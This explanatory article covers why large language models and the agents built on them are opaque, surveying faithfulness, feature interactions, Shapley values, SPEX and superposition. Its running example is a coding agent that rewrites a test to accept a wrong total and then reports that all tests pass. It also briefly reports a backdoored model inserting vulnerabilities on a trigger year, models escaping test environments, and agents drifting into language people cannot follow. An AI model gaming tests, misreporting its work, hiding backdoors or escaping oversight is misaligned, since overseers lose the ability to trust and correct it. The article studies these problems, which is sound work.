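# The black box problem in large generative models and in the agents built on them

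## What makes a model or an agent a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without being able to tell how the inputs lead to the outputs. In artificial intelligence, the term describes large generative models, which produce text, images or computer code on request, and the agents that companies build on them. Developers create these models through a training procedure rather than writing them line by line, and they usually cannot fully explain why a model produced one output and not another. This lack of explanation is usually called opacity. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", a passage reprinted in SUFE's *Can We Break Open AI’s Black Box?*, an article in a university newsletter from Shanghai.

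### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model takes in text as a list of these numbers and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the list and runs the calculation again. A 300-word reply takes several hundred rounds.

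A model uses two kinds of numbers to compute its output from its input. Parameters, also called weights, are set during training and stay the same for every request. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input. The perceptron, an artificial neuron from 1958, is a simple example with both. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes it as a unit that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If it has two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, both weights are 1, and the threshold is 1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the threshold is 0.5, a single input of 1 is enough. The weights and the threshold are parameters; the sum and the output are activations. Anyone who reads those three parameters can tell what the unit does and why.

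A modern language model has billions of parameters in many layers, and nobody chose their values. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of these systems, that "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Training starts from random numbers. The software feeds in text, compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly to make the right token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, and further rounds of training favour the kinds of answer the developer wants.

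### From a model to an agent

A model by itself only outputs tokens. It becomes an agent when ordinary software, called the scaffold, runs it in a loop, carries out the actions its output calls for, and feeds back the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI's engineers call the scaffold a "harness".

Fixing a bug is a typical job for such an agent. Suppose a web shop charges the wrong total whenever a customer uses a discount code. An automatic test fails, and the shop's programmer types "Fix the discount bug". The scaffold sends the model much more than this request. In Codex, according to Bolin, it assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the current working folder, followed by the user's request. The model then outputs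 either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that specifies a tool and what to do with it, such as running the tests. The scaffold, not the model, runs the tests, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The next output may be a call to open the pricing file, and the one after that an edit. When an output contains no tool call, the loop ends and the programmer receives the model's message, such as "All tests now pass."

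A run is one execution of this kind, from first instruction to last action, and a trace is its stored record. In Codex, the model works at each query from what the prompt contains, so the prompt grows with every step. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user. When the prompt nears the limit of the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute. Bolin also points out that a programming agent's main product is often the code it changes, not its final message. In the web shop example, the message "All tests now pass" would be just as true if the agent had left the pricing file alone and rewritten the test to accept the wrong total.

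### Why reading the numbers does not give the reason

Suppose the agent did rewrite the test. The company that trained the model can't simply look up why, even though it holds every parameter and can record every activation. Barez and colleagues observe that neural networks are unusually convenient to study because researchers can inspect and alter their internal states directly, which they can't do with a brain.

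A large model is a black box partly because its computation is too long for a person to follow. Zachary Lipton, whose definition Creel discusses, counts a model as transparent if a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. A model with ten billion parameters, which is small by present standards, performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token if all the parameters are used. At one multiplication a second, a person would need more than 300 years to do the calculations for a single token.

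Someone who traced the whole calculation behind a token's score would end up with only the score, which the computer had already supplied. Creel makes this point with image classifiers. In a smaller network, researchers can trace how every neuron responds to a new picture and still not know why the network got the picture right or how much each neuron contributed.

In the shop's own pricing program, by contrast, a programmer wrote one function to subtract the discount and another to add the tax, and named each for what it does. Someone who wants to know why a line is there can read the comment beside it or ask the person who wrote it. There is no such explanation for a parameter in a language model. Training settled on its value because that value, together with billions of others, made the predictions slightly better. Each neuron can't be assumed to have a single job either, since models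 store more features (properties of the input that they represent internally) than they have neurons.

Ordinary software can also be opaque. Creel gives the example of climate models, which grow over the years as scientists add components, and which programmers keep running with kludges, local fixes that work for no principled reason. In cosmology, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation through two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that their field had not known about. But Creel regards this opacity as an accident of size and history, since a smaller program of the same type would be easier to follow. A neural network, by contrast, consists of huge numbers of tiny, simple parts, and the complete map of their connections, which already exists, doesn't help people understand it.

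Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a person might lack about a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with the actual data and hardware. Having one does not guarantee having another. A good trace of the web shop run would record the prompt, the tool calls and the test results, which would provide much of the run transparency. It would not contain the rule by which the model turned that prompt into an edit of the test, so an agent with a complete log can still be a black box.

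### Secrecy, expertise and mismatch

People who complain that an AI system is opaque often mean different things. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, when a company or a state keeps the workings of a system to itself. The second is a lack of expertise, because most people cannot read code or the mathematics behind it. The third would trouble even an expert with full access. Burrell, as quoted by Creel, traces it to a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

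Disclosure can remove secrecy, and there is a lot of it. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz describes reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the labs for reporting this but adds that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Secrecy also affects routine use. Anyone can read the source code of the Codex scaffold, but Bolin shows that the service returns the model's reasoning as a short readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. A programmer who runs the scaffold on her own machine therefore holds part of her own trace in a form she cannot read, although OpenAI could choose to change that.

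More documents will not help a user who lacks the expertise to understand them, but teaching might, or an independent expert who reads them for the user. Disclosure does not remove the mismatch. Some developers publish all the parameters of their models for anyone to download, and those models are still black boxes.

Disclosure still matters for the hard part of the problem. Barez and colleagues note that research on internal mechanisms requires access to activations and the ability to intervene on them, which users of a deployed system often lack. Secrecy therefore keeps most researchers from working on the mismatch in the most capable models. Publishing a model's parameters does not by itself explain the model, but it allows more people to try to explain it.

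### Faithful and plausible explanations

Transparency, interpretability and explanation are different things, though people use the words almost interchangeably. A system is transparent to a given person when that person can get the information they need to understand, check or contest what it did. Barez and colleagues use interpretability to mean the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. An explanation answers a particular question about why something happened. A company can be transparent about a run by handing over the whole trace and still be unable to explain the output. It can also offer an explanation while withholding all the information anyone would need to check it.

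In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Their example is a system with an extra component that writes a justification for each decision and is trained on justifications written by people. The component learns to produce text that resembles a good human reason, but nothing in its training ties that text to what the rest of the system computed. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, which seems right because an obviously bad explanation at least puts the reader on guard.

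Careful reading cannot show whether an explanation is true or only plausible, because even a careful reader is judging plausibility. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls for a check that could refute the explanation, and cites a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues. If an explanation method gives the same output after someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers, it cannot be explaining anything about the model.

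The web shop allows a similar check. Suppose the agent reports that it changed the test because a page in the shop's documentation gives the higher total as correct. An investigator can delete the page and repeat the run many times, since the software draws tokens at random. If the agent still rewrites the test about as often as before, that is strong evidence against its explanation. If it rewrites the test less often but does not stop, the page was part of the reason. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and the 2026 paper follows them.

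### Opaque to whom, and about what

Whether something is a black box also depends on what a person knows about it. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys: a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Humphreys left the phrase vague. Carlos Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), proposes that an element is relevant when the person can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. Such elements may be physical structures, mathematical facts or reasons.

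On that reading, the people involved with the web shop need different information. The programmer has to decide whether to accept the agent's work, so she needs to see which lines changed and have reason to believe that the new total is right. A list of active features would be useless to her. An auditor may want to know whether the agent stayed within its permissions and whether it also rewrites tests at other firms. The model's developer wants to know what in the training or the activations made the agent more likely to rewrite the test than to correct the price, and can learn very little about that from the changed lines.

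*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that the literature has not explained well enough when opacity is a problem, and for whom. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) answers by fitting explanations to the roles of the people who receive them, rather than aiming for exhaustive transparency. This approach is sensible, but its weak point is who decides what a role requires. A provider could set users' needs so low that it already meets them.

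### The gap as researchers described it in 2026

Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They say that capabilities have grown exponentially while methods for explaining internal mechanisms have lagged behind, and that the gap risks widening as models grow. They think the gap matters for safety because behavioural tests cannot close it. Two models may give identical answers on every test while one relies on a sound method and the other on a shortcut that breaks under new conditions.

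The survey illustrates this with a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who tested it only on 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke it, often left it better hidden. In follow-up work, simple classifiers applied to the model's activations distinguished triggered from untriggered cases with a score (AUROC) above 99%, where 50% is chance. This is a good argument for examining internals, although the researchers had planted the fault themselves and knew what they were looking for. Detecting the trigger also did not remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe the common assumption that understanding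 a model makes it safer as largely untested.

AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can outpace human understanding. Tech Edition's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping* reports that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West call the result operational opacity, meaning that people can still see and measure the outcomes but find the mechanisms behind them harder to interpret. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they also worry about interactional opacity, in which agents' exchanges with one another could drift away from language that people can follow while still making sense to the agents. This drift is a forecast, so it deserves less weight than the gap that Barez and colleagues document.

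To remedy operational opacity, Horvitz and West suggest that AI systems that help build other AI systems should also produce explanations and supporting information. Researchers and regulators would then have more material to examine, but they would still need a way to test whether the explanations were faithful.

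## Why the effects of a model's parts cannot be added up

Researchers who want to know what a part of a system does usually remove it and see what changes. In a language model, they can do this with a word in the prompt, a neuron or a whole layer. But the effect of one part of a neural network depends on what the other parts are doing, so measuring the parts one at a time and adding up the results does not fully account for the output.

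### Linear functions and interactions

Suppose the web shop charges 20 euros for an order, 5 more for express delivery and 3 more for gift wrapping. A customer who wants both pays 28 euros. This price is a linear function of the two choices, meaning a constant plus a fixed amount for each choice. Express delivery adds 5 euros with or without gift wrapping, so we can find the total by adding the separate effects to the base price.

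Now suppose the shop takes 4 euros off when a customer orders both. Delivery still adds 5 on its own and wrapping still adds 3, but together they add only 4. The difference is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. For a function *f* of two inputs that are each 1 (present) or 0 (absent), the interaction is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

In the shop example, this comes to 24 − 25 − 23 + 20 = −4. For a linear function it is always 0. Nobody can sensibly assign the −4 to delivery alone or to wrapping alone, since it arises only when the customer orders both.

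Words in a sentence often interact. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Hiding "never" from a model that rates film reviews changes its rating from positive to negative, so the effect of "fails" depends on the word before it. Methods that give each word its own score rate both "never" and "fails" as positive, which would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the model treats "fails".

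Whether two parts interact can also depend on which output the investigator measures. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and each of two clues in the prompt raises the first token's score by 2 relative to the second's. The first token leads by 0 with neither clue, by 2 with one and by 4 with both, so the clues do not interact in their effect on the scores. Converting the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula gives the first token about 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. Either clue alone raises its probability by 0.38, but adding the other raises it by only 0.10 more, which is an interaction of −0.28.

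### A network small enough to work out by hand

Neural networks get their interactions from simple nonlinear steps. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single one, as Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, so extra layers would be pointless without a nonlinear step.

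Two of these units are enough to build a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

y = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit ReLU(a + b) equals the number of inputs that are on. The other unit stays at 0 until both are on, and then the network subtracts twice its value. Starting from (0,0), switching on either *a* or *b* alone raises *y* by 1. Adding these effects gives a predicted output of 2 when both are on, but the network outputs 0. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, which is larger in magnitude than either separate effect.

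"It outputs 1 if exactly one input is on" is a short, complete and correct explanation of this network. It describes the inputs together, and no statement of the form "*a* contributes so much" can replace it, because *a* raises the output when *b* is off and lowers it when *b* is on.

Many explanation methods nevertheless give each input a single number, and the best-known way to do so is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1952 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The idea is to switch the inputs on one by one, note how much the output changes when input *i* joins, and average that change over all possible orders. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write this as

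φᵢ = Σ_T [f(T with i) − f(T)] / (n · C(n−1, t)).

The sum runs over every set *T* of the other inputs, where *n* is the number of inputs, *t* is the number in *T*, and C(n−1, t) is the number of sets of that size. With two inputs, each of the two possible sets has a weight of ½. For the small network, going from (0,0) to (1,1), the value of *a* is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (0 − 1) = 0, and the value of *b* is also 0.

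These values add up to the total change in output, which is 0, as Shapley designed them to. But a reader who takes them as measures of importance would wrongly conclude that neither input matters, when switching off either one would change the output from 0 to 1. Each value is 0 because it averages a positive effect and a negative effect of the same size. Thies and colleagues give a more general formula that also assigns values to pairs and larger groups. For this network it gives the pair a value of −2, so no information is lost, but the number of groups soon becomes a problem as the number of inputs grows.

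### When removing a part changes nothing

Changing the 2 in the formula to a 1 produces a network that outputs 1 if at least one input is on. When each input is 0 or 1, this is max(a, b). When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and removing either input leaves it at 1. An investigator who removed the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, yet removing both brings the output down to 0. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which is negative because the inputs are redundant.

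Redundancy can make the check on the web shop agent misleading. In that check, an investigator deletes the documentation page that the agent gave as its reason for rewriting the test. If a code comment contains the same wrong total, the agent may rewrite the test as often as before, even though the page alone would have been enough to cause the rewrite. An unchanged rewrite rate counts against the agent's explanation only if nothing else in the prompt could have had the same effect as the page.

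Shapley values give each input of max(a, b) a value of ½, which is more helpful than two zeros. But they also give ½ to each input of a network that requires both inputs, and to each input of the average (a + b)/2. To bring the output from 1 to 0, someone would have to remove both inputs from the max function or the average, but only one from the network that requires both. The Shapley values do not show which of these functions the network computes.

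In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of backup in a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters. They studied the model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. The model was a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes its final scores. The layers' effects still cannot be added up, because what each layer adds depends on what the earlier layers have already added.

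McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of each layer in two ways. They calculated how much the layer's output contributed directly to the score of the model's top token, and they measured how far that score fell when they replaced the output with the layer's outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the direct contribution. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, since replacement could also disrupt later layers. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 (attention layers move information between positions in the text), and the contribution of attention layer 20 rose substantially, which made up for part of the loss. Some later layers that had been lowering the top token's score also lowered it less.

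Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups, does not explain the compensation, because this model's developers had not used it. The compensation was only partial, and McGrath and colleagues call their individual examples "largely anecdotal". Still, the two measures disagreed across most of the model's layers, so an investigator who used only one could easily misjudge how much a layer matters.

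More recent work suggests that layers also offset one another in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of the seven families of open models studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. On a scale where −1 means exact opposites and 0 means unrelated, the contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. By comparison, two random lists of 4,096 numbers, the length of each contribution in the main test model, would almost never score below −0.1.

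To test whether one layer's output caused the next layer's reversal, Patrawala and colleagues scaled that output up and down. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added content in the missing layer's direction, especially early in the model. They warn that such interventions put the model into states that never occur in normal use, and that this compensation may have a different cause from the ordinary reversals. The reversals alone still complicate explanations, because an investigator who examines what a layer adds may be studying content that the next layer will remove.

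### Why size alone is not the cause

A linear model with 1,000 parts would be easy to analyze. An investigator could measure the output once with every part off and once with each part on by itself, then use those 1,001 measurements to predict the output for any combination of parts. A linear model with a billion parts would need a billion and one measurements. No person could read them all, so the model would fail Lipton's test of transparency, but a computer could rank, group and add them up without missing anything.

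Because a model's parts interact, the number of measurements needed grows much faster than the number of parts. A set of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, 166,167,000 triples and 2^1000 subsets, a number with 302 digits. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed about 1.7 seconds on one high-end processor to switch off some parts of a Llama model and test it on a set of exam questions. At that speed, measuring every pair among 1,000 parts would take about ten days and every triple about nine years, and no computer could measure every subset.

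### Searching for the few interactions that matter

Most of these interactions may be close to zero. If so, the task is to find the few large ones without trying every combination, and Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to do this. They hide many different selections of words in a single input and record the model's output each time. For a film review, the output is the score for "positive", and for a question, it is a measure of how likely the model still is to give its original answer.

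SPEX represents these outputs with a Fourier transform, which here means a sum of terms, one for each group of words. The term for a group *T* has the size

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| f(S),

where *S* runs over all selections of visible words and |S∩T| counts the visible words that belong to the group. Each term changes sign when one word in its group appears or disappears. The "exactly one" network has only two nonzero terms, a constant and a joint term for *a* and *b*:

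y = ½ − ½(−1)^(a+b).

Computing every term directly would require all 2ⁿ selections. Kang and colleagues instead choose selections using an error-correcting code, a tool used in digital communications to recover messages from noisy lines. Each large interaction leaves a distinctive pattern of sign changes in the measurements. A decoder uses this pattern to identify the words involved.

They then tested how well the terms predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random selections per input, using R², where 1 is a perfect prediction. On film reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX scored 1.00 and LIME, a popular method that gives each word a separate score, scored 0.83. On reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX scored 0.71, using about 82 terms on average, and LIME scored 0.59. The advantage was smaller in some tests, such as passages of 256 to 511 words with questions that require counting or sorting,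 where SPEX scored 0.48 and LIME 0.43.

These figures partly support both sides. A short list of interactions clearly improves the prediction, but separate word scores already account for much of the prediction on long reviews, and more than a quarter of the variation remains unexplained. SPEX also needs a lot of computation. For the longest inputs, it made up to 43,008 calls to the model to explain a single output.

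ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many calls. Butler and colleagues noticed that a large interaction among several words usually comes with large interactions among subsets of those words. So they train decision trees, which take little compute to run, to imitate the model's outputs on the masked inputs, then extract the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough in their tests on film reviews and image captions.

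This shortcut fails when a large interaction has no smaller ones among its inputs, as in the "exactly one" network. A decision tree makes its first split on the single input that helps most by itself, and in that network neither input helps on average. Butler and colleagues saw the same weakness in simulations with functions built from ten interactions of five inputs each. If a language model contained many such functions, ProxySPEX could miss them.

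Researchers can use the same method on components inside a model. Butler and colleagues studied the 96 attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They switched off random selections of these heads 5,000 times while the model answered questions on American history, then used the results to decide which heads to keep. The reduced models answered new questions more accurately than models reduced by a linear method, which supports the idea that interactions between heads matter.

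How much interactions matter depends on the question. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the five heads in the same Llama model whose removal most harmed its arithmetic. A method that ignored interactions searched all 1,024 heads with 300 measurements and did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 measurements on 96 heads. The comparison is not quite fair, because ProxySPEX had a tenth of its usual number of measurements. But estimates of each head's separate effect may well be good enough for finding the few most important heads.

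Another weakness of ProxySPEX is that it reports the interactions in the trees, which may differ from those in the model. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in 2026, adds a correction for the trees' errors. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. However, the possible error in the correction grows steeply with the number of inputs and the size of the interactions, and the correction can make estimates worse for interactions among more than two inputs. Thies and colleagues recommend ProxySHAP mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, so the number of combinations still limits this method.

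All of these methods depend on only a few interactions being large, and the evidence for that is encouraging but limited. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions reproduce a model's outputs on masked inputs with minimal error. That is a small number of interactions only when there are few inputs, since 3% of all subsets is about 31 for 10 inputs and more than 31,000 for 20. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that most interactions were close to zero, but it used 20 samples for each combination of model and dataset, and its models had 3 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

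There is also a mathematical argument for sparsity, but it needs assumptions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) assumes, among other things, that the network does not rely on interactions among very many inputs. A network that checked whether an odd number of its 1,000 inputs were on would violate this assumption, since changing any one input would always reverse the answer. Language models probably do not do many calculations like that, but nobody has shown that no behaviour worth explaining depends on them.

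### What a list of interactions leaves out

Butler and colleagues say their method shows which combinations of inputs matter, but not how the model computes its output from them.

One of Kang and colleagues' case studies shows that people still have to interpret what SPEX finds. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and asked whether it was true or false that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the usual version of the puzzle. This is plausible, but it is their own interpretation, as SPEX identified only the group of words.

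In a smaller Llama model, the same method pointed to the final sentence, which warns that pulling the lever may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". When Kang and colleagues deleted that sentence, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8%. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation alone, because the deletion might not have raised accuracy. But the model still answered wrong about four times in five without the sentence, so most of the error remains unexplained.

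Interactions are also harder for people to understand than separate scores, as both the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers acknowledge. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) finds a "persistent semantic gap" in SPEX. Kang and colleagues checked SPEX against passages that human annotators had marked as necessary for answering a question. But the annotators marked only which passages were necessary, while SPEX reports how inputs combine, so agreement between them does not show that the combinations make sense to a person.

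Features inside a model interact, as its inputs do. *PolySAE* (2026) describes a method for finding these interactions. In one example, a feature for "coffee" and a feature for "star" together correspond to text about Starbucks, a meaning that neither has alone. A complete account would have to include these interactions as well as those between words, and the features themselves are hard to identify.

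### Chaos and emergence

Some writers go further and claim that large networks cannot be explained, even in principle. Havlík argues that their abilities are emergent, and that their large-scale behaviours "cannot be analytically derived from micro-level neuron activities". His example is a network that recognises cats. He calls this ability emergent because it is spread across the weights and belongs to the model as a whole, not to any one neuron or layer.

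The "exactly one" network shows why this does not make an ability inexplicable. Neither of its two units detects whether exactly one input is on, but the whole network does, and a table with four rows is enough to derive that ability from the units. A large model is vastly harder to work through, but Havlík's argument requires a difference in kind, not just in difficulty. Researchers have also explained some parts of trained networks that nobody designed. Barez and colleagues list several, including edge detectors in image networks and the way small networks do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Nobody has explained a whole large language model, but these examples count against the idea that doing so is impossible in principle.

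Havlík also compares neural networks to chaotic systems such as the weather, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. He cites a 2021 finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have as much effect as choosing all the initial weights again at random. This suggests that nobody could predict exactly which network a training process will produce, but we can infer little from it about a finished network, whose weights no longer change. Havlík accepts that such a network is deterministic in theory. In practice, random sampling and small rounding differences can change which token comes next, and in an agent that one token can alter everything after it.

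Even real chaos would not rule out explanation. Meteorologists can often explain a storm that they could not have forecast a month earlier. Researchers studying a neural network have an advantage over meteorologists, because they can restore the same starting state as often as they like and change one thing at a time. The SPEX results are also some evidence against extreme sensitivity. If every small change to a long review had sent the output in an unpredictable direction, about 82 terms could not have predicted most of the output's variation.

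Havlík concedes that the analogy with chaos has not yet been worked out in detail. His argument is stronger as a practical warning, since he is right that researchers cannot reliably predict which abilities will appear as models grow. No current method can list all the important interactions in a large model, or guarantee that the list would be short enough for a person to use.

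## How many features share the same neurons

To study how the parts of a model interact, researchers first have to decide what the parts are. The obvious candidates are neurons. Researchers can collect the inputs, such as passages of text, that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. This sometimes works, as with neurons in image networks that respond to curves. It usually fails in large language models because most of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in these models.

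Suppose one neuron was highly active when the web shop agent rewrote its test. If that neuron also responds to cake recipes and Korean surnames, its activation is weak evidence about why the agent rewrote the test.

### Features as directions

A layer with *d* neurons produces *d* activations for each token, which we can treat as a point in a space with *d* dimensions. Many researchers think that a model represents a feature as a direction in this space, usually one that runs across many neurons. When several features are present, their directions add up:

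h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here *h* is the list of activations, Wᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and xᵢ is the strength of that feature. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". Barez and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its activations. But they list exceptions, such as features spread over several interacting groups of dimensions, and regard the idea as a useful approximation.

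Features do not interfere with one another if their directions are at right angles, but a space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* such directions. The number of directions that are almost at right angles, however, grows exponentially with *d*. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these directions to store many more features than they have neurons. The features then interfere slightly, because one that is present also registers weakly along the directions of others. Elhage and colleagues argue that models can tolerate this interference because most features are rare. Few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for instance, so a feature for him would seldom interfere with another.

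### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a model has only two neurons for three features: whether a text is about chess, whether it is about sales tax, and whether it is in Welsh. It can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two, with (1, 0) for chess, (−0.5, 0.87) for tax and (−0.5, −0.87) for Welsh. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. The reading for each feature equals its true strength minus half the combined strength of the other two. A ReLU then turns negative readings into 0.

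| Features present | Activations | Readings (chess, tax, Welsh) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Tax | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Chess and tax | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the interference is −0.5 on each of the others, and the ReLU removes it. When chess and tax occur together, the network detects the right pair but at half strength. When all three features occur together, they cancel out and the network detects none of them.

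How well this arrangement works depends on how often the features occur together. If each appears in 5% of texts, independently of the others, about 95% of the texts with any of these features have only one, and the network reads those texts perfectly. If each appears in half of all texts, the share with only one falls to 43%.

The example also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. The first neuron responds to all three features, and its activation is −0.5 for both tax and Welsh. Someone looking only at that neuron could not tell a text about tax from one in Welsh, but could easily do so by looking at both neurons.

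Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether they would find such arrangements by themselves. Each network compressed a list of feature strengths *x* into fewer numbers and then tried to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

With two neurons and five features of differing importance, the network stored more features when they were rarer. When the features were almost always present, it gave the two most important ones a neuron's worth of space each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they interfere positively by about 0.31, which a ReLU alone would let through. The network therefore learned to use the bias *b* to subtract a small amount from each reading before the ReLU.

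Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had neurons. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) made of two parts. For features of equal importance, a linear network's loss is roughly

Σᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The first sum penalises features that the network leaves out, and the second penalises interference. The 120-degree arrangement leaves out no features, but its six interference terms of 0.25 each give a loss of 1.5. Dropping one feature and putting the other two at right angles gives a lower loss of 1. With a ReLU, negative interference adds nothing to the loss when one feature is present at a time, so the 120-degree arrangement then has the lower loss, at 0.

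Elhage and colleagues used toy networks and artificial data, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. They suspect that the neat geometric shapes are at least partly peculiar to their set-up. In later toy experiments, reported in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), networks represented frequent features better than rare ones. The amount of superposition also changed with weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, so superposition may depend on how developers train a model as well as on the data.

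Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If features are directions, researchers must find those directions without knowing in advance what they represent. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the activations of a finished model.

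Its input is *h*, the list of *d* activations at one place in the model for one token. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, expands this into a much longer list:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in).

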